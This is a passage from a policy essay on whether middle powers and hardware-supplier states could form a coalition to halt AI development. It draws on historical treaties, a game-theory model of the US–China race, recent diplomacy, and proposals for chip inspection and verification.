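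Franklin (2026) is more hopeful that middle powers will press for safety, because their rift with Washington gives them more room to act independently. Even so, he proposes measures compatible with continued progress: mandatory safety rules, incident reporting and emergency planning. He chose these partly because governments may resist anything that delays AI's economic benefits.

### Political support for a halt

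No national government or parliament outside the United States and China appears to have backed a halt to AI development. The closest support comes from individual lawmakers. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) counts more than 150 in the United Kingdom and Canada who warn of an extinction-level threat and call for binding limits, up to a ban.

Miotti runs ControlAI, which campaigns for such limits, so the count comes from an advocate. Even if all these lawmakers sat in the two national parliaments, they would make up less than a tenth of the members. Neither country makes leading AI chips or the machines that print them.

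ControlAI helped write the middle-power proposal, but Miotti's article gives the United States the leading role. He wants it to ban superintelligence at home and then work with other countries on an international agreement.

### Treaties that the largest powers refused

States have often made rules without the largest powers. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. Before the negotiations ended, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that left developing countries without limits, and President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. China ratified it but had no limit to meet. The remaining members needed Russia to bring the protocol into force. Russia ratified it in 2004, after the EU had agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

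Members did not penalise the United States for staying out of the Kyoto Protocol. Barrett pointed out in 1998 that the protocol had no mechanism to deter free-riding. It also could not stop members from leaving. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, when its emissions were far above its limit, and faced no penalty. Most other members met their limits, some by buying credits from abroad, but global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. American emissions began to fall in the late 2000s, mainly because of cheap natural gas and a recession.

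The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines had more influence on outsiders. Canada and a network of campaign groups promoted it outside the usual disarmament talks, where any state could block a decision. The United States, China, Russia and India stayed out. The treaty relied on stigma and imposed no sanctions on non-members. More than 160 states joined, and together they destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines.

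The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991, and China says it has stopped exporting them. The Mine Ban Treaty explains only part of this restraint, because the United States had banned its own exports in 1992, before the treaty existed. In 2024 the United States supplied mines to Ukraine, which was a party to the treaty.

The behaviour of Russia, which is outside the treaty, eventually drove some members out. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had accepted the ban for more than a decade. They decided to leave in 2025, after Russia had laid mines across much of Ukraine, because they wanted mines to defend themselves against a Russian invasion. Members of an AI coalition could face the same pressure if American or Chinese AI gave a hostile neighbour a military advantage.

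The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons shows how the likely members of a hardware coalition behave when restraint conflicts with American protection. None of the nine nuclear-armed states joined. The United States urged its NATO allies to vote against starting negotiations, and in 2020 it asked countries that had ratified the treaty to withdraw. More than 70 countries have joined anyway, but the nuclear-armed states have kept their weapons and are modernising them.

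Germany, Japan and South Korea stayed away from the negotiations. The Netherlands attended and cast the only vote against the treaty. These countries are four of the five main hardware suppliers, and all rely on American nuclear weapons for their defence. The fifth, Taiwan, is not a member of the United Nations and had no vote.

### Charges on foreign companies

These three treaties cost non-members almost nothing. The United States and China responded much more forcefully when other states tried to charge their companies.

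In January 2012 the EU began requiring airlines to hold permits for the emissions of all flights to and from European airports, including the parts outside European airspace. More than twenty countries, including the United States, China, India and Russia, met in Moscow to plan countermeasures. China told its airlines not to comply and held up orders for European-made Airbus aircraft. The US Congress passed a law allowing the government to forbid American airlines from taking part.

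In November the EU suspended the rule for flights to and from other continents, before airlines had to hand over any permits. The charge would have added only a few euros to most tickets, but the EU wanted to protect an industry that sold aircraft to China. The dispute still helped produce a worldwide scheme in 2016, under which airlines offset some of the growth in their emissions. That scheme is weaker than the European rule, but countries outside the EU agreed to it.

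Canada gave way much faster in 2025. It had introduced a 3 per cent tax on the revenue that large digital companies earned from Canadian users, and the first payments, mostly from American companies, were due on 30 June. President Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June. Canada dropped the tax two days later, and the talks resumed. Even so, on 1 August the United States raised its tariff on many Canadian goods from 25 to 35 per cent.

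Canada was unusually exposed because it depended heavily on American customers. Britain, France and Italy kept similar taxes through 2025 despite American threats. This suggests that a coalition's members would differ widely in how much pressure they could withstand.

A dispute over carbon emissions from ships tested a much larger group. In April 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body that regulates shipping, voted 63 to 16 to approve a plan to set a worldwide fuel standard and charge ships for excess emissions. The United States had already walked out of the talks. Before the adoption vote in October, the United States threatened the plan's supporters with tariffs, visa restrictions and extra port fees.

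Saudi Arabia then proposed postponing the decision for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49. Greece and Cyprus, two EU members with large shipping industries, abstained. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the opponents as a group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia.

In September 2026 the plan survived another round of negotiations largely intact, although the United States and several oil producers had pushed to weaken it, as Schuler reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (2026). According to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026), several delegations raised a new objection in the next round, arguing that the shipping treaty did not allow mandatory payments.

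The adoption vote planned for 4 December 2026 did not take place. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blames a handful of countries and reports that most still supported the core design. Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026) reports the explanation of the IMO's head, Arsenio Dominguez, that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make it harder to write guidelines and verify compliance later.

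Members agreed instead on the outline of a new text, which Carbon Brief says weakens the earlier measures. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned. The United States still rejects any global carbon charge and proposes voluntary rewards for cleaner ships, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026).

The shipping dispute is a bad sign for a coalition that would have to keep dozens of governments together under American pressure. Threats helped break up a majority in six months, even though the measure would have cost the United States very little compared with a halt to AI development. But opponents could block the shipping plan because the IMO had to formally adopt it, whereas the Netherlands and Taiwan would not need anybody's vote to stop exporting chipmaking machines and chips.

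### A treaty that brought outsiders in

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best example of a coalition that grew by penalising outsiders. Members stopped trading the chemicals, and some products containing them, with countries that had not joined. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that each new member shrank the market open to outsiders, until staying out was no longer practical.

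South Korea joined in 1992, partly to escape the trade restrictions. Taiwan could not join a UN treaty, but it followed the rules of this one so that members would keep trading with it. Richer members also created a fund to help poorer ones replace the chemicals. Eventually every UN member state joined.

A hardware coalition could copy this design by selling chips and machines only to countries that accepted restraint, as members of MIRI's treaty would.

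The United States led the negotiations for the Montreal Protocol, which limited ozone-depleting chemicals. It was one of the largest producers of those chemicals, and its biggest manufacturer, DuPont, came to support limits while developing substitutes it could sell. The protocol could take effect only once countries accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. Large economies then used trade restrictions to bring in smaller ones. A coalition without the United States or China would start with less than a fifth of the world's AI compute and try to bring in the two largest users.

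The ozone problem was also easier to solve. Barrett calculates that the benefits of a ban so far exceeded its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. The treaty mainly had to attract poorer countries and stop production from moving to non-members. The American and Chinese governments do not see a halt to AI as worth adopting alone, and no substitute for more capable AI promises the same profits or military power.

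Barrett later considered adding trade restrictions to a climate treaty modelled on Kyoto and warned that restrictions strong enough to work might lack credibility and legitimacy. Outsiders might doubt that members would give up so much trade. A chip embargo would have the same credibility problem, since Taiwan and South Korea would be threatening to stop selling some of their most valuable exports.

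Governments sometimes bear such costs for years. European states have kept up sanctions on Russia since 2022, despite higher energy prices and lost trade, because they see Russia as a threat to their security. Members of a restraint coalition would have to fear AI development at least as much. The five main hardware suppliers have given little public sign that they do.

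## Bringing the United States or China into the coalition

A coalition too weak to stop both powers might still win over one of them. Amadori and co-authors count on this in the later stages of their middle-power agreement. Because members would restrict trade with outsiders, each new member would make joining more attractive and staying out more costly. Eventually either power could badly weaken the other by joining, so each would have reason to fear that the other might join first and leave it isolated. Amadori and co-authors think both might then stop racing and join, provided this happened early enough.

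For either government to switch, four things would have to be true:

1. With its help, the coalition could stop the other power or slow it a great deal.
2. The coalition could do so before the other power built superintelligence with the chips and methods it already had.
3. The government would rather see nobody build superintelligence soon than keep its own chance of building it first.
4. It would believe that the other power might really join.

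China would have the most reason to doubt the second point. If it joined and stopped its own work, American developers would keep about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute, and even a three-year freeze in chip supply would probably delay them by about two years at most.

The United States has a different reason to stay out. It already gets the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, without accepting any limits on its own AI. Joining would be worth more to Washington if the supplier states first refused to restrict those sales, but they would then sell more machines to Chinese firms.

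The two powers could also agree to resist the coalition together, so neither would fear isolation. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) describes a November 2026 declaration in which the United States, China and Russia jointly defended the immunity of state officials in international courts. "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer," said Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank. Rival powers that object to outside constraints on their officials may also object to constraints on their laboratories, although the three leaders were not discussing AI development.

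### The race as a stag hunt

Whether a government would rather nobody built superintelligence depends on how it compares that outcome with building it first or having a rival do so. Carlsmith argues that the AI race may be less hopeless than the prisoner's dilemma people often describe, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example, a government expects a 50 per cent risk of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes.

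If the rival rushes, the government has a strong reason to rush too, because winning would both lower the risk of extinction and leave the government in charge if humanity survived. If the rival holds back, rushing would raise the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points.

Carlsmith does not put numbers on how much each government values winning, so the values here are illustrative. Extinction is worth 0 to a government, survival under its own leadership 1, and survival under its rival's leadership 0.5. If neither rushes, survival is worth 0.75, the average of 1 and 0.5. If both rush, each has an even chance of winning.

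| This government's choice | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| Rush | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.35 |

If the United States and China each believe they do best by matching the other, mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, because neither country gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, only the race would be stable.

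Trust matters a great deal in a stag hunt. With these numbers, the government should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 46 per cent likely to do the same. Carlsmith warns that predictions of a race can therefore be self-fulfilling.

The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the government sees life under its rival as little better than extinction. If life under the rival has value *v*, mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2, which exceeds the 0.5 from rushing alone only if *v* is above about 0.11.

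Restraint is more likely if each project could cause a catastrophe independently of the other. If both sides raced, humanity would then survive only if both projects were safe, a chance of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If one side races, racing too would be worth 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 to the other, less than the 0.20 from holding back, so mutual restraint would be the only stable outcome.

A government that doubts the danger may not want mutual restraint, as Carlsmith points out. Suppose American leaders put the risk from a race at 2 per cent, see no risk in restraint, give themselves a 75 per cent chance of winning, and value losing half as much as winning. They would value a race at 0.98 × (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.86 and mutual restraint at 0.75. President Trump may be closer to this view than to Carlsmith's example. At his November meeting with Xi, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according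 to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller model to examine when two self-interested states, a frontrunner and a laggard, would pause work on superintelligence. Each state must either race or pause. In the model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Pausing removes that risk but makes the state less likely to win.

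Four quantities determine their choices. The capability gap measures how far ahead the frontrunner is. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where losing carries no penalty, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, measures how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. The fourth is uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

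Depending on these quantities, the two states end up in one of four strategic worlds:

| World | What the states do | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Both see catastrophe as so costly that racing is not worth it |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Both prefer a mutual pause but fear that the other will race |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | The laggard sees a chance to overtake and fears catastrophe less |
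| Preemption | Both race | Fear of the rival winning outweighs fear of catastrophe, especially when the states are nearly level |

The main result is that a moratorium can serve both states' interests once they consider losing control harmful enough. This threshold is lower when the winner's advantage is smaller, and moderate uncertainty also makes pausing more attractive.

A simplified version shows how bad a catastrophe must be for pausing to be the better choice. Suppose the two states are level, a state that races always beats one that pauses, and each has an even chance of winning safely if both pause. If the winner takes everything, pausing together is worth 0.5 to each state and racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*. Pausing is better only if *C* exceeds 2.3, meaning that a catastrophe is more than 2.3 times as bad as a safe win is good. If *W* is 0.7, the loser keeps 0.3 and the threshold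 falls to 1.3.

The result is sensitive to the assumed risk. Roussel and colleagues base their figure of 15 per cent on surveys about a broad range of catastrophes, and note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, the winner-takes-all threshold in the simplified version rises from 2.3 to 9.

Roussel and colleagues accept that the prospects for a moratorium are currently limited but think fear of uncontrolled AI is growing. They cite a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition and employs two of the paper's seven authors, ran the poll, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the finding. American public opinion may eventually influence the US government, but it is little guide to how Chinese leaders see the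 danger.

### What other countries could change

The model has only two players because so few countries have the computing power and talent to compete. Other countries could still change the choices those two face.

The coalition could penalise racing. In the stag hunt example, a penalty worth 0.05 would lower the level of trust needed for restraint from 46 to 31 per cent. To make racing unattractive even when the rival races, the penalty would have to exceed 0.15, or 15 per cent of what the government hopes to gain by surviving in charge. Trade sanctions are unlikely to cost that much.

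Protecting a country that holds back could work better. In the example, such a country gets 0.20 if its rival races, but would get 0.675 if the coalition stopped that rival. A 32 per cent chance of stopping the rival would be enough to make holding back better than racing. A coalition that cannot guarantee success might therefore still persuade one power to join, although this calculation assumes that the coalition does nothing if both powers race.

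Reducing the winner's advantage would help too. Before anyone builds superintelligence, middle powers could negotiate terms for sharing the benefits of AI, so that the country that comes second loses less. These terms would be hard to enforce, because a country with superintelligence might ignore them.

Independent evidence of danger might be the easiest way to influence both governments. Findings from Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, could lead each government to see losing control of AI as more harmful. Publishing evidence of a powerful new capability would carry some risk, because it could also make winning the AI race look more valuable.

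An embargo on chips could narrow the capability gap between the United States and China, because the United States would at first lose far more new compute. Judging by the model, a narrower gap would make both countries more tempted to race. The American lead in installed chips would limit this effect.

### An American-led coalition

The best-known plans for a coalition with only one of the two powers put the United States in charge. Amodei proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that democracies secure the AI supply chain, expand quickly and deny chips to their adversaries. The democracies would gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in *Situational Awareness* (2024), arguing that a comfortable American lead would leave time for safety work near the end of the race.

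Both plans start by speeding up. Restraint would come later, through what Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", in which the leader slows down but stays ahead. The leader can slow down only while its lead lasts, which might not be long, since Scher and colleagues estimate that China is six months behind.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, objects that no country would win a race to superintelligence because nobody knows how to control it. Katzke and Futerman argue that racing also increases the danger of war between the great powers. Carlsmith is wary of slowing down in ways that let authoritarian states gain ground, but he also worries that international restraint could concentrate power over AI in too few hands. An American-led coalition would reduce the risk of authoritarian states gaining ground, but it could make the concentration of power worse.

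If the United States accepted restraint from the start, the coalition could do much more than third countries could alone. It could contain up to 90 per cent of the world's AI compute and nearly every important supplier outside China. American export law would help enforce the embargo, and members would keep American military protection while China retaliated.

Chinese developers would still have the other 10 per cent or so. If their compute stayed constant and algorithms improved threefold a year, they would advance at about 48 per cent of the normal pace. They would need about a year to make up a six-month lag, and after three years they would have passed the point where American developers stopped by about 11 months of normal progress. Copying published American methods could speed them up. The coalition could therefore cause a long delay, but a lasting halt would require China's agreement.

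### A coalition with China but without the United States

China would add less compute than the United States and be politically harder to include. All countries other than the United States, including China, together have about 28 per cent of the world's AI compute. If they switched all of it off and American capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, world compute would return to its previous level in about four months.

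| | United States inside, China outside | China inside, United States outside |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible share of compute inside | 90% | 28% |
| Progress outside after a three-year freeze in compute | About 11 months beyond today's frontier | About 17 months beyond today's frontier |
| Suppliers likely to take part | Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany | Perhaps some European suppliers |
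| Main retaliation | Chinese limits on minerals and components | Loss of American parts, AI models and military protection |

The second row gives progress in months at the normal pace and assumes all the suppliers take part. The gap between the two coalitions is therefore only the six months by which China trails. But Taiwan would be very unlikely to join a coalition that included China and opposed the United States, and Japan and South Korea would be very reluctant. If they kept supplying American companies, the American delay could shrink to almost nothing.

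China could still help by agreeing to stop and letting inspectors check. American officials often justify their country's AI development by citing Chinese competition. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that staying ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A Chinese halt that outsiders could verify would weaken this argument. American officials might reply that the trailing country naturally wants the leader to stop.

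The Soviet Union tried something similar with nuclear weapons. It stopped its nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania urged both to stop testing and offered to help monitor a halt. The Reagan administration refused and carried out more than twenty tests before the Soviet Union resumed its own in February 1987. The Soviet Union halted testing again in October 1991, and this time the United States followed when Congress imposed a temporary pause the next year. But the Cold War had ended by then, and the United States had much less to fear from stopping.

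### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

The American and Chinese governments began talking about AI more regularly in September 2026. They held a first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September.

The visit produced two written commitments on AI: a dialogue about its risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

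The American text calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese text uses "AI" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the wording does not mean that the two governments agreed to limit AI that exceeds human ability. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), it is also unclear what either government must report through the channel.

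CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that by 11 November Bessent was saying the AI dialogue had begun.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they agreed that guardrails for AI were good. The next day Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's view that the two countries should keep AI under human control, but does not mention an agreement on military AI.

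The two leaders could also have recorded an agreement in the declaration they issued with Vladimir Putin that day. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) summarises the declaration as covering UN reform, fuel supplies, legal immunity and the dangers of nuclear war.

These contacts make cooperation slightly more plausible, because regular talks give the two governments more chances to build trust. But the contacts did not commit either country to slowing AI development, and the two continued to compete. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

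### Hosts, inspectors and guarantors

Third countries had no role in the written commitments on AI. They have recently provided venues for other negotiations between the United States and China. Trump and Xi met in South Korea in 2025, and their September agreement extended the results of trade talks in Kuala Lumpur. A host can make it easier for the two sides to meet but has little influence over what they agree.

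A country that hosted large data centres for both powers would have more leverage. Its government could admit inspectors and cut off the electricity if either power broke an agreement. Carlsmith mentions that states could also build data centres to be vulnerable to attack, so that nobody could safely keep using them if cooperation collapsed. Neither power is likely to move its most important AI work abroad on those terms, so this arrangement would suit a few shared projects better than a whole national industry.

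Inspectors from other countries could make a pause easier to accept, because the United States and China would each fear that the other's experts would steal secrets. Britain has unusual expertise in testing AI, but Beijing would see British inspectors as American allies. Switzerland, Singapore or Brazil might be more acceptable to both sides, though each would need to train many more specialists. Mixed teams could pair British experts with officials from countries that Beijing trusts more.

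Supplier states could also help count chips. TSMC knows how many AI processors it has made, the memory makers know how many stacks they have sold, and ASML knows where it has installed its machines. Inspectors could compare these records with the chips that each power declared. These checks would work well for American companies that rely on TSMC, but much less well for Huawei, which gets its chips and some of its memory from Chinese factories. Smuggled chips would be harder to trace in either country.

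Algeria showed in 1981 how a third country can act as a guarantor. Iran and the United States did not trust each other to exchange American hostages for frozen Iranian money, so Algeria's central bank acted as the go-between and could release the money once Algeria confirmed that the hostages had left Iran.

The hardware suppliers could do something similar with chips. They would keep supplying both powers for permitted uses, but stop deliveries to either one if inspectors found it had broken the pause. Both governments would have to accept the arrangement in advance, and suppliers would face less retaliation than if they imposed an embargo on their own. A cheater would still have the chips it already owned, so deterring a quick breakout would require inspectors to have access to existing data centres as well as control over new deliveries.
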